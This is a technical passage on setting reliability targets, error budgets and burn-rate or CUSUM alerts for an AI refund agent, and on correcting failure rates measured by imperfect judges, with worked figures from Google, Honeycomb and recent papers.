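A target copied from another source has the same weakness as a copied threshold for a runtime check. For example, Arthur suggests targets such as correct outcomes above 95% and invented claims below 2%, but doesn't show how it derived either figure.

Teams can usually rule out a target of 100%. Besides the arguments from cost and change, Google points out that customers wouldn't experience perfect reliability even if a service achieved it, because other systems lie between them and the service. For example, a bank can delay a refund that the agent handled perfectly. A team with a 100% target also spends all its time reacting, since every failure is a breach. With agents, there may also be no agreed standard for being right every time, for example if two experienced employees would decide 2% of refund requests differently.

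#### The measured baseline

Current performance is a natural starting point for the objective. In Google's worked example, 3,557,865 of 3,663,253 requests succeeded over four weeks. That is 97.123%, which Google rounds down to a first objective of 97%. The same rounding would turn the refund agent's 92.7% into an objective of 92%.

Google's first book advised against basing an objective on current performance, because a team can commit itself to an unnecessarily strict target. The later workbook accepts the method when a team has no other information, provided it has a process for revising the number. For an agent, a target that is too lenient seems more likely, because customers may find its current 92% success rate unacceptable. Google also requires the people responsible for the objective to agree that they can meet it under normal circumstances, so the refund team can't just raise the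 target to 95% without a way to reach it. The team could restrict the agent to simple returns until it succeeds on 95% of those.

Many teams lack a baseline. Splunk, another vendor of monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. Help Net Security reports that 62% of them frequently rely on agents to work out why their systems broke, and that more than half of all respondents have no way to measure whether the agents are right. The survey covers agents that diagnose faults rather than serve customers, but a refund team without a judge also lacks a baseline.

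*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) shows why it is risky for such a team to use a benchmark score instead. The paper's benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of the records. Gupta ran the tasks in their original wording and in altered versions with the same correct result. The mild changes replaced words with synonyms, reordered the conditions or wrote dates differently. The stronger version added irrelevant details, rephrasing and corrections in the middle of the task, as customers often do.

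Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% on the stronger version. On 6,000 refund tasks with a budget of 300 failures, those rates would produce about 190 and 710 failures, respectively. A team that relied on the original benchmark score would expect to meet its objective easily, but would have more than twice as many failures as its budget allows.

The exact size of the drop deserves little weight. Gupta's design gives 160 runs per level of rewording, so the percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes. Those runs repeat the same 20 tasks eight times each, so two tasks that failed every time after rewording could explain the whole difference. Both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old, and a newer one might lose less. The conclusion rests instead on the fact that a score applies only to the requests used to measure it. A benchmark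 harder than the shop's real requests would make the agent look less reliable than it is. Benchmarks are more useful for comparing two versions of the agent before a release, when both face the same tasks.

#### The cost of failing and the cost of preventing it

A baseline shows what the agent achieves today. Whether to demand more depends on what a failure costs and what it would cost to avoid. Suppose the refund team has these options, with invented figures for 30 days:

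| Prevention | Cost | Failed tasks | Extra cost per additional failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 440 (7.3%) | – |
| A rule check on the refund tool | $1,500 | 300 (5%) | $11 |
| The rule check, and staff review of 1,125 risky tasks | $6,000 | 180 (3%) | $37.50 |
| Staff review of all 6,000 tasks | $24,000 | 60 (1%) | $150 |

The last column shows the extra spending per additional failure prevented. Moving from 5% to 3%, for example, costs $4,500 more and prevents 120 failures, or $37.50 each. The team should keep adding prevention as long as a failure costs more than preventing one. If the average failure costs $25 in lost money and support work, the team should stop at the rule check, which gives a target of 95%. If it costs $50, staff review of risky tasks is worth paying for, and the target should be 97%.

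The result is only as accurate as the estimated cost of a failure, which has to include other people's losses. A customer who receives $8 instead of $80 has lost $72, but the mistake looks like a saving in the shop's accounts. A team that counted only the shop's money would tolerate underpayments indefinitely. The cost of prevention should also include the delays that reviews impose on customers whose refunds were correct. An average treats one $8,000 mistake as equal to 320 mistakes of $25, which is misleading when the shop can't reverse the loss.

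#### What users would get otherwise

Whether a failure rate is an improvement depends on what the agent replaces. Suppose the team applies the same definition of failure to 500 refunds that employees handled last year and finds 20 wrong. The employees were right 96% of the time, so an agent that is right 95% of the time makes slightly more mistakes. The shop might still accept that if the employees took three days and the agent takes three minutes. If the employees also answered within minutes, customers would gain nothing from the change.

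The comparison must cover the same kind of request for the agent and the employees. If the agent handles the easy refunds and passes the difficult ones to employees, the employees' error rate will rise even though they work as well as before.

### Honeycomb's target for its query assistant

Honeycomb has documented how it set and revised a target of this kind in 2023. Customers of its monitoring product search their data by building queries. That May, the company released Query Assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn plain-English questions into queries. Query Assistant was hardly an agent by the definition used here, because it produced a single query rather than carrying out a task over several steps.

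Honeycomb set the target at 75% successful requests over seven days. A request counted as failed if an error occurred while calling OpenAI, reading the model's output or running the query. When the error budget was four hours from running out, the system sent a message to the team's chat. Honeycomb firmly advised against waking anyone for this alert.

The company said it chose such a low number because of its employees' experience with the feature and because the feature wasn't critical. ZenML's *Natural Language Query Interface with Production LLM Integration*, a summary of an account by Honeycomb's Phillip Carter, reports a success rate of 76–77% at launch. The first target was therefore just below the assistant's success rate, as in Google's method of rounding down a baseline.

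The target was also tolerable because the alternative was building queries by hand, and many newcomers had struggled with this and left. Users could still build a query by hand if the assistant failed. In *All the Hard Stuff Nobody Talks about when Building Products with LLMs*, Willison quotes Carter's description of the model's output as "non-destructive and undoable". A wrong query wasted a few seconds of the user's time, which is less serious than a wrong refund that moves money.

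The team then studied the failures. According to ZenML, many people asked "what is my error rate" and triggered the same error, and a change to the prompt raised the success rate by 6% within a week. Engineers also wrote code to repair queries automatically, such as by removing a column the model had attached to the COUNT operator, which doesn't take one, before running the query. Honeycomb raised the target to 80% because it was "clearly doing better than 75%". ZenML reports a later success rate of about 94%.

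Honeycomb based its revised target on performance, which can turn each improvement into an obligation, a risk Google describes. It limited that risk by keeping the target well below what it achieved. For similar features, it recommended starting with a target of at least 50% and going no higher than 90%. That advice was based on 2023 models, so its numbers are not a suitable guide today.

A larger problem was that the indicator counted every query that ran, whether or not it answered the question. In one case from Honeycomb's own records, a user marked a result as wrong because the query left out what the user had asked about. The query had run, so the request counted as a success. Automatically repaired queries also count as successes, although removing a stray column only makes a query run and can't make it the right one. The 94% therefore measures how often users got a working query, and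 the share who got a correct answer may have been much lower. This was still a reasonable place to start for an assistant whose users can see and edit each query.

### From a task target to a step requirement

Once a team has a target for whole tasks, its engineers will want to know how reliable each step has to be. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step fails fatally with probability *q*, the steps are independent, and nothing repairs a failure. The task then succeeds only if every step does:

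task success rate = (1 − q)ⁿ

For 20 steps and a target of 95%, solving for *q* gives

q = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

Each step may therefore fail fatally about 0.26% of the time, or once in 390 attempts. Longer tasks and stricter targets leave less room:

| Steps in the task | Allowed failure rate per step, 95% target | Allowed failure rate per step, 99% target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02% | 0.20% |
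| 10 | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 82% of 20-step tasks. According to ZenML, Carter avoided chaining model calls in Query Assistant because 90% accuracy on each call means much lower accuracy over several calls in a row.

Gupta's results loosely fit the pattern, though the two types of task differ in more than length. Scheduling tasks took 2.1 tool calls on average and always succeeded, while travel tasks took 5.4 and succeeded 87.5% of the time. The 87.5% is also puzzling, because Gupta describes five tasks of each type with two runs per setting, and no whole number of successes out of 10 or 30 runs gives that rate.

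#### When the steps depend on each other

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. A confusing request makes several steps more likely to fail, so fatal mistakes cluster in the same tasks. Since one fatal mistake ruins a task, clustering lowers the number of failed tasks for a given failure rate per step.

Suppose 1% of an agent's steps fail, and a task fails if any of its steps does. If the failures are independent, 18% of 20-step tasks fail. If the failures all occur in 5% of the tasks, where each step fails 20% of the time, the average is still 1% per step, but only about 5% of tasks fail. An engineer therefore can't calculate the task failure rate from the average step failure rate alone.

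However the steps depend on each other, the probability that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Twenty steps that each fail 0.25% of the time can therefore make at most 5% of tasks fail. The 0.26% figure is thus close to a safe requirement even when the steps aren't independent, though it may be stricter than necessary.

#### When the agent repairs its mistakes

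The formula counts only fatal failures. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the permitted error rate per step rises to q / (1 − r). In Gupta's tests with injected faults, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%. At that rate, an agent could make errors in 1.3% of the steps in a 20-step task instead of 0.26%. A more elaborate agent that also reflects on its failures recovered from only 67% and needed more extra tool calls to recover.

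These recoveries involved explicit errors such as timeouts, so the rate is weak evidence about silent failures. Repairs also fail when they share the cause of the original mistake. If the model misreads "the blue one" when it picks the order, it may well misread it again when it checks its choice. So although clustering reduces the number of failed tasks when nothing is repaired, it can also prevent the repairs a team was counting on.

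Honeycomb's *Fast and Close to Right* (2025) describes a case where repair seems to work very well. In the company's tests, some models correctly answered only about 60% of narrow questions about query results, such as which web address had received the most requests. Yet agents almost always succeeded at finding the cause of a known fault, a task that took several steps. If each of five steps had a 60% chance of success and no errors could be repaired, only about 8% of investigations would succeed.

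Honeycomb explains that most of the small errors weren't fatal. The agents noticed contradictions and tried another route, and a sum that was off by one didn't matter when the real problem was a hundred times larger than everything around it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the company ran these tests on its own very clean demonstration data and the narrow questions weren't steps in the investigations. Mistakes with refunds are also harder to undo. An investigating agent can start again after a wrong guess, but an agent that has paid the wrong amount can't always get the money back.

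The operators should therefore measure success on whole tasks and use the step requirement to decide which steps to improve. They don't need to divide the allowance equally. Of the refund agent's 5%, they might allow 3% for applying the returns policy, which is the hardest part, and 0.5% each for identifying the customer, finding the order, calling the refund tool and writing the reply. They can also use the guarantee about sums as a test. If the measured failure rates of the steps add up to 4% but 7% of tasks fail, either a measurement is wrong or tasks are failing in a way that nobody has listed.

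## Burn-rate alerts and how to recalculate them for agents

With a target for whole tasks, the refund agent's operators can decide which failures should interrupt someone. An alert that fires whenever the success rate of recent tasks falls below 95% would be too sensitive, because the target allows ten failures a day and a single failure in a quiet hour can bring the rate below 95%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the 2018 workbook, recommends alerting instead on events that consume a large share of the error budget.

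### Four qualities of an alert

Google compares alerting rules on four qualities:

- **Precision** is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event. If 6 of 10 pages do, precision is 60%.
- **Recall** is the share of significant events that trigger an alert. If the agent had eight such events and six caused a page, recall is 75%.
- **Detection time** is how long the alert takes to reach someone after the problem begins.
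- **Reset time** is how long the alert keeps firing after someone has fixed the problem.

A more sensitive rule usually has better recall and a shorter detection time, but lower precision. Reset time matters because an alert that is still firing can't signal a new failure. SoundCloud wants its alerts to stop soon after a repair so that they can page someone again if the problem returns.

### Six alerting strategies

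Google develops its recommendation in six steps, using the example of a service with a target of 99.9% over 30 days. The target allows 43 minutes of downtime in that period.

The simplest rule fires when the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches the 0.1% that the target allows. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds. Its recall is good, but its precision is low because ten minutes at a 0.1% error rate uses only 0.02% of the month's budget. A team could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its target. The refund agent handles one or two tasks in ten minutes, so every failure would trigger this alert.

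Lengthening the window to 36 hours improves precision because the alert fires only after an event has used 5% of the budget. It still detects a total outage in about two minutes, but the outage stays in the average, so the alert keeps firing for the next 36 hours.

Another way to filter out brief spikes is to require the error rate to stay high for a set duration, such as an hour, but this makes detection much worse. A total outage takes as long to trigger the alert as a mild one, and in that hour it uses 140% of the month's budget. If a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, an alert with a ten-minute duration never triggers, because each recovery resets the timer. Each five-minute failure uses almost 12% of the month's budget.

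Google therefore advises against durations. SoundCloud does use short ones, such as two minutes for its fastest paging alert, because when a service has only just started receiving traffic, a brief burst of errors dominates the average over every window and would set off all the alerts at once. Durations are riskier when traffic is sparse. Nobl9's *From Sparse Metrics to Actionable Alerts*, a vendor's case study, describes a service that sometimes received one request every few hours. A rule with a one-hour duration missed a critical event because the data points were too far apart to satisfy it.

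The fourth strategy uses the burn rate, which is the observed failure rate divided by the rate the target allows. Google's alert fires if the service has used 5% of its budget in the last hour, which corresponds to a burn rate of 36. It detects problems quickly and with good precision, but a service with a burn rate of 35 runs out of budget in 20.5 hours without ever triggering it.

Combining several burn rates closes that gap. A high threshold over one hour catches sudden failures, a lower one over six hours catches slower ones, and a third alert opens a ticket for slow losses over three days. The team has more settings to maintain, and one severe incident can set off all three alerts unless the software suppresses the duplicates. The three-day window makes the reset time even longer.

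The final strategy adds a second, shorter window to each alert, usually a twelfth as long as the first. The burn rate has to exceed the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the service has lost a meaningful part of its error budget, and the short window shows that it is still losing budget. For the one-hour alert, the short window lasts five minutes, so the alert stops about five minutes after the errors do instead of an hour later. Google recommends this strategy for most services, although it has more settings than any of the others. *How to implement multi-window, multi-burn-rate alerts with Grafana Cloud* (Dedesko and Mariani, 2025) still uses Google's page thresholds and its 99.9% target.

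### Where the thresholds come from

At a burn rate of 1, a service uses its budget evenly over the objective's period, so one hour uses 1/720 of a 30-day budget. At a burn rate of 14.4, an hour uses 14.4 times as much, or 2%. In general:

burn-rate threshold = share of budget spent × objective's period ÷ alert window

Google's three recommended alerts follow from this:

- 2% in 1 hour: 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4
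- 5% in 6 hours: 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6
- 10% in 3 days: 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1

An alert fires at a failure rate equal to its threshold times the failure rate that the target allows. The last column below applies this to the refund agent, which handles about 8 tasks an hour if they arrive evenly around the clock.

| Google's alert | Long and short window | Burn rate | Failure rate, 99.9% target | Failure rate, 95% target | Failures needed by the refund agent |
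|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour, 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 72% | 6 of 8 |
| Page | 6 hours, 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 30% | 16 of 50 |
| Ticket | 3 days, 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 31 of 600 |

The thresholds depend on the period as well as the target. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* sets up the two pages for a 95% target over 28 days, which lowers the threshold for the faster page to 13.44. (The article gives 6.72 for the slower page, but 0.05 × 672 ÷ 6 is 5.6.) To trigger the faster page, its author had to make the test service fail 67.2% of requests. The article also gives a formula for how long an alert takes to fire:

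time to fire = (1 − target) ÷ failure rate × alert window × burn-rate threshold

If every refund task fails, the one-hour page therefore takes 0.05 ÷ 1 × 60 × 14.4 ≈ 43 minutes to fire. The formula is easy to misuse. The article gives an example with a 99.9% target, a 1% failure rate and an alert that fires when 1% of the budget is used in one hour. It multiplies by the 672 hours in the period instead of the burn-rate threshold of 6.72, and so gets 67.2 hours for the alert to fire. The correct answer is about 40 minutes.

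### Pages that almost never fire

The failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the burn rate has a ceiling:

highest possible burn rate = 1 ÷ (1 − target)

The highest possible burn rate is 1,000 for a 99.9% target but only 20 for 95% and 10 for 90%. Google briefly notes that at a 90% target, an hour of total failure uses just 1.4% of the budget, so an alert set at 2% can never fire. In *error budget is all you need part 1*, yair_stark (2022) calculates that the lowest target at which the one-hour page can fire is 1 − 1/14.4, or about 93.1%. The same calculation gives 83.3% for the six-hour page. With a target of 75%, like Honeycomb's first one for Query Assistant, the highest possible burn rate is 4, so neither page could fire.

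With a 95% target, the one-hour page can fire, but only at a 72% failure rate. yair_stark thinks a threshold this high makes sense because the target already allows 2,160 minutes of downtime a month. That argument is reasonable for a service that is either up or down, but less convincing for wrong refunds, since each one costs someone money and customers may not report them.

Suppose a careless edit to the agent's instructions raises its failure rate to 30%. It now makes 60 mistakes a day and uses up its budget of 300 in five days, a burn rate of 6. The failure rate is less than half of what the one-hour page requires, so the long window crosses its threshold only if at least 6 of the 8 tasks in an hour fail, which has a probability of 1.1%. The six-hour page does better because its threshold is exactly 30%, and chance will soon push the measured rate above it.

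The problem is worse at 20%, because the agent makes 40 mistakes a day and its average is well below both page thresholds. The team can rely only on the three-day ticket, which doesn't page anyone.

The short window can also be empty. If tasks arrive at random, half of all five-minute periods contain no refund task, so they have no failure rate to calculate. Depending on how the monitoring software treats missing data, the page might not fire even when every task is failing.

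### Tickets that fire by chance

The three-day ticket has the opposite fault. It fires often when nothing has changed, because failures vary by chance. If each of *n* tasks fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of exactly *k* failures follows the binomial formula:

P(k failures) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

An agent that runs exactly on target has *p* = 0.05. Over 600 tasks, it fails 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A ticket opens when more than 5% of tasks fail, which here means at least 31. The probability of that is 45%, so in ten separate three-day periods, the agent would cross the threshold four or five times without having become any worse.

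The short window filters out few of these false alarms. It requires more than 5% failures over six hours, or at least 3 of 50 tasks, which happens by chance in 46% of six-hour periods.

A large service that runs exactly on target would also cross this threshold about half the time, but it needs only a little headroom to avoid doing so. If it receives a million requests in three days and its error rate is 10% below the limit, it will average 900 errors where 1,000 are allowed. Random variation will raise the count to 1,000 less than once in a thousand periods. The refund agent with the same relative headroom has a 4.5% failure rate and still crosses the threshold 24% of the time. Its failure rate has to be about a third below the limit for this probability to fall to around 1%.

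Low traffic therefore causes different problems at different targets. In Google's example, a service gets 10 requests an hour and has a 99.9% target, so a single error uses 13.9% of the month's budget and pages someone immediately. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, but a 10% failure rate is 100 times the permitted 0.1%.) The refund agent has almost the same traffic, but one failure among 8 tasks gives it a burn rate of only 2.5. It takes so many failures to page someone that chance alone almost never does it, and the false alarms appear as tickets instead.

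### Remedies and their costs

#### Changing the period or the target

A shorter objective period lowers the burn-rate thresholds. With a 7-day period, using 2% of the budget in an hour corresponds to a burn rate of 0.02 × 168 = 3.36, or a failure rate of 16.8%. The page can now fire, but only 2 failures among 8 tasks are enough to trigger it. An agent on target has a 5.7% chance of that in any hour, which would give about 41 false pages a month. The result at the end of each period also becomes less certain. Chance typically moves a monthly count of 300 failures by about 17, or 6%, and a weekly count of 70 by about 8, or 12%.

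For low-traffic services, Google suggests negotiating a lower target if a few errors don't justify waking anyone. This helps at a 99.9% target, where the alert is too sensitive, but makes things worse at 95%, because the one-hour page could never fire if the target were lowered to 90%.

#### Counting failures instead of measuring rates

yair_stark proposes comparing the number of failures directly with the budget. The refund agent's one-hour page would then fire at more than 6 failures (2% of 300), however many tasks arrived. This fixes a real problem with uneven traffic. At night, when the agent might handle two tasks an hour, two failures are a 100% failure rate but use only 0.7% of the month's budget. In a busy afternoon hour with 30 tasks, 7 failures are only 23% but use more than 2%.

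He also says that counting removes the lower limit on the target, but this is true only in busy hours. In his example, a service gets a million requests a month with a 90% target, so 2% of its budget is 2,000 bad requests. It receives about 1,390 requests in an average hour, so an hour in which every request failed wouldn't trigger the alert unless traffic was at least 44% above average.

#### Requiring a minimum number of events

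Some monitoring tools suppress an alert until there is enough data. GitLab's *Add option for configuring minimum SLO samples*, a change to its monitoring code, lets operators set a minimum sample size so that customers with little traffic don't cause alerts that nobody can act on. Grafana instead offers a minimum number of failures, which applies to every alert window. Grafana warns that an alert may never fire if traffic is too low to reach that number.

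If the refund agent's operators require a minimum of 30 tasks, the one-hour page won't fire at normal traffic, even if every task fails. A longer window collects enough tasks but delays the alert. Nobl9's team settled on four windows, from 15 minutes to 12 hours. The longest sends a chat message, and the shortest two send pages. A single slow request triggered the 12-hour alert. The request turned out to be an early sign of a growing problem, but it could just as easily have been an isolated delay.

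#### Adding synthetic tasks

Google and Grafana recommend creating artificial traffic when there are too few real users. For the refund agent, a program could send requests for invented orders to a test copy of the shop. Whoever writes these requests knows the right outcome, so a program can check the records without a separate judge.

But synthetic tasks cover only the situations that someone thought of. SoundCloud runs probes that play a test track, and they can succeed while a song that has just become popular won't play. The company doesn't page anyone on these results, partly because a few probes take a long time to reveal a low error rate. Google adds that successful artificial requests can hide real failures. The operators should therefore count synthetic tasks separately. If they added 200 a day to the real tasks and all 200 succeeded, the refund agent could get 10% of real tasks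 wrong and the combined failure rate would still be 5%.

#### Pooling similar agents

Suppose the shop has ten agents with the same traffic and target, all running on the same model. Together they handle 6,000 tasks in three days, with 300 expected failures and a standard deviation of 17. If a model update raises the failure rate of all ten from 5% to 6%, the 60 extra failures are well beyond normal random variation. The refund agent alone would have 6 extra failures, which is about the size of its normal random variation.

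Pooling also hides problems that affect only one agent. If the refund agent's failure rate doubles while the other nine stay the same, the pool gains 30 failures, which could be due to chance. Google recommends pooling services that can fail for the same reason, such as an outage in a shared database, and keeping slower alerts for each individual service. For agents, the obvious equivalent of the shared database is a shared model or harness.

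### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

All the alerts described so far discard evidence when it leaves the window. A sequential test updates its evidence after each task, so it can respond quickly to a large change and still detect a small one that persists. The best-known version for this purpose is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which hospitals use to monitor deaths after surgery.

The operators choose an acceptable failure rate and a worse rate that they want to detect, here 5% and 10%. Each outcome gets a score according to how much more likely it is at the worse rate. A failure is twice as likely at 10%, so it scores log(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 0.693. A correct outcome is slightly less likely and scores log(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.054. A failure therefore outweighs about 13 correct outcomes, which gives a simple rule:

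1. Start at zero.
2. Add 13 points for each failed task and subtract 1 for each correct one.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Alert at 100 points, then start again.

At a 5% failure rate, an average run of 20 tasks adds 13 points and subtracts 19, so the total tends to stay near zero. At 10% it adds 26 and subtracts 18, and the total climbs. The limit of 100 controls the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

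*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) compared CUSUM with other methods, all set to give false alarms about equally often. When the failure rate rose from 10% to 15%, CUSUM detected the change after 330 patients on average, compared with 400 for both a chart of failure rates in separate blocks and a moving average that gives recent patients more weight. The refund agent handles 330 tasks in less than two days, and at that volume the charts would give about one false alarm every seven weeks. The dissertation *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates* also found that CUSUM tends to detect increases better than counts in a moving window.

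Neuburger and colleagues consider CUSUM the hardest of the charts to construct and interpret. An operator can't tell from a score of 70 how many refunds went wrong, so the alert should include the count. Neuburger and colleagues also assumed that the normal failure rate is known and constant. In practice, it may vary with the season, and the chart would then show a seasonal rise in failures as a deterioration in the agent.

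CUSUM can take a long time to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. With 13 points per failure, the total rises on average only if more than 1 in 14 tasks (7.1%) fail. At a 6% failure rate, the total tends to fall, and an alert takes about two weeks. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that analyses of CUSUM charts with the wrong settings usually assume that the total rises after a change, which doesn't happen here.

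#### Evidence from language models

These methods also assume that each task fails independently. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this assumption describes deployed models poorly, because users respond to earlier answers, tools create feedback, and updates change the model's behaviour. Xie still recommends sequential alarms, but with methods that allow for dependence between interactions.

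Dependence between failures can make false alarms much more likely. Suppose an alert fires at 40 failures in 600 tasks. An agent on target has a 4.2% chance of reaching 40 if its failures are independent. If failures come in pairs, for example because each misread product page affects two customers, the chance rises to about 12%.

Researchers have begun to test such alarms on language models, and the results suggest that detection needs a lot of data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small question-answering model received increasingly difficult prompts, with few human labels to judge it by.

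The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at about step 530. False alarms stayed below the chosen limit of 15%.

Changes are even harder to detect in short streams. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors with a false-alarm limit of 5%. In one test, the best detector caught 6.7% of changes, barely more than the false-alarm limit. In another, the detectors that met the limit caught at most 11% of changes within 33 turns of dialogue. A refund conversation is too short for this kind of monitoring, so the operators should track the failure rate across many tasks.

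*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead uses CUSUM to detect unusual behaviour within a single run, after learning what healthy runs look like. That is closer to a runtime check than to an alert about the agent's overall failure rate.

### Recalculated alerts for the refund agent

The operators can now choose thresholds based on how many false alarms they will accept and which changes they need to catch. The rules below count failures in separate blocks of tasks. Each alert fires as soon as the count reaches its threshold, and the count returns to zero at the end of the block. Defining blocks by tasks instead of hours keeps quiet nights from distorting the failure rate.

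| Notification | Fires at | Burn rate at threshold | False alarms in 30 days | Delay if all tasks fail | Delay at 30% failures | Delay at 10% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 5 failures in 10 tasks | 10 | 0.04 | 36 minutes | 8 hours | 31 days |
| Page | 9 failures in 50 tasks | 3.6 | 0.09 | 65 minutes | 3.7 hours | 4.3 days |
| Ticket, simple count | 40 failures in 600 tasks | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.8 hours | 16 hours | 2 days |
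| Ticket, CUSUM | 100 points | – | 0.4 | 58 minutes | 3.8 hours | 1.1 days |

The false-alarm figures are for an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time. The figures for the count rules come from the binomial formula. For example, such an agent has a 0.076% chance of 9 or more failures in 50 tasks, so 120 blocks of 50 tasks a month give an average of 0.09 false pages. The CUSUM figures are approximations. All the delays are averages, and those for the count rules assume the change happens at the start of a block.

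A sensible choice is to use both pages and the CUSUM ticket. The team would get a false page about every eight months and a false ticket about every ten weeks. The simple count is easier to explain, but takes almost twice as long to detect a rise to 10%. The agent makes 40 mistakes, or 13% of its monthly budget, before the simple count detects the rise, compared with about 22 before CUSUM does.

The jump to 30% failures now triggers a page in under four hours, after about nine wrong refunds. The 10-task page is useful mainly when nearly everything fails. If such failures usually produce error codes, an ordinary alert on those codes could replace the 10-task page.

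The delays also hold only if a judge assesses every task correctly and immediately. A judge's mistakes would change both the false alarms and the delays. If the team judges only 30 random tasks a day, each delay becomes almost seven times as long, and CUSUM takes about a week to detect a rise to 10%.

At its current failure rate of 7.3%, the agent would trigger the simple-count ticket in about three of every four blocks. These alerts would be correct, because the agent is over its budget, but the team would learn nothing new from them. Until the team fixes the known problems, it could use thresholds recalculated around 7.3%, so that a ticket means the agent has become worse.

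## Estimating the failure rate with a judge that makes mistakes

The refund agent's alerts are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. A web server usually reports its own errors, but an agent's response often shows no sign that anything went wrong, as Devineni points out in *SLO Design for Agentic AI Systems*. A person or a program therefore has to judge the outcome, and every available judge makes mistakes.

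### Sources of judgment

The refund team could use any of these sources:

| Source | Delay | Coverage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state test | Seconds | Tasks whose right result someone wrote down beforehand | Fails sound work that differs harmlessly from the expected result |
| Rule applied to the records | Seconds | Every task, but only the mistakes the rule describes | Passes mistakes that break no rule |
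| Model judge | Seconds to minutes | Every task | Varies with the model and prompt |
| Human review | Hours to days | A sample | Misses some failures, and reviewers disagree |
| User complaints | Days to weeks | Failures that users notice and report | Misses most overpayments |
| Reversals, when staff or a bank correct a payment | Days to months | Mistakes that someone found worth correcting | Misses small losses |

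End-state tests can be too strict, although they seem the most objective. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the rule-based scoring of web-agent benchmarks with expert labels and found that the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts had labelled successful.

Human review is the usual standard for testing the other sources, but people make mistakes too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) study an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Two people independently labelled 80 of its conversations and agreed on 90% of them, but one found 15 defective and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had missed a real defect. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and found that 8 were not.

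### The apparent failure rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of failed tasks that the judge marks as failed, and specificity is the share of correct tasks that it marks as correct.

If *p* is the true failure rate, the judge flags failed tasks amounting to *p* × sensitivity of the total. It also wrongly flags some of the correct tasks, which make up 1 − *p* of the total. Adding the two gives the rate on the dashboard:

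apparent failure rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the refund team has improved its agent, and only 4% of tasks now fail. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Over 6,000 tasks:

- 240 tasks fail. The judge flags 192 of them and misses 48.
- 5,760 tasks end correctly. The judge wrongly flags 288 of them.

The dashboard therefore shows 480 failures, or 8%. The agent appears to have exceeded its budget of 300 by 180 failures, when it actually has 60 left. Even a flawless agent would appear to fail 5% of the time and use up the whole budget.

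Specificity matters most here because correct tasks outnumber failed ones 24 to 1. If the judge caught every failure but its specificity stayed at 95%, the measured failure rate would rise to 8.8%, further from the true rate of 4%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would lower the measured rate to 4.2%.

The judge's mistakes also cause false alerts, because an agent that fails exactly 5% of its tasks would appear to fail 8.75% of them. The page that fires at 9 failures in 50 tasks would go off falsely about three times a month instead of about once a year. The CUSUM ticket would open about every two days, because the apparent rate is above the 7.1% at which its total starts to climb. The team should therefore recalculate both thresholds around 8.75%.

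### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true failure rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%.

The correction is accurate only if the team knows the judge's error rates. If specificity is 94%, the 8% failure rate on the dashboard corresponds to a true rate of 2.7%. At 96%, it corresponds to 5.3%, and the agent is over its budget. Below 92%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible. An error in sensitivity changes the result less. If sensitivity is 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate is 4.6%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 tasks that people have confirmed as correct.

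The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates failed tasks from correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that corrected estimates become unstable as J falls, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

No correction can help if the judge never flags anything. The coffee brand's automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. Zhang and colleagues note that when the apparent rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

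### How accurate model judges are on agent tasks

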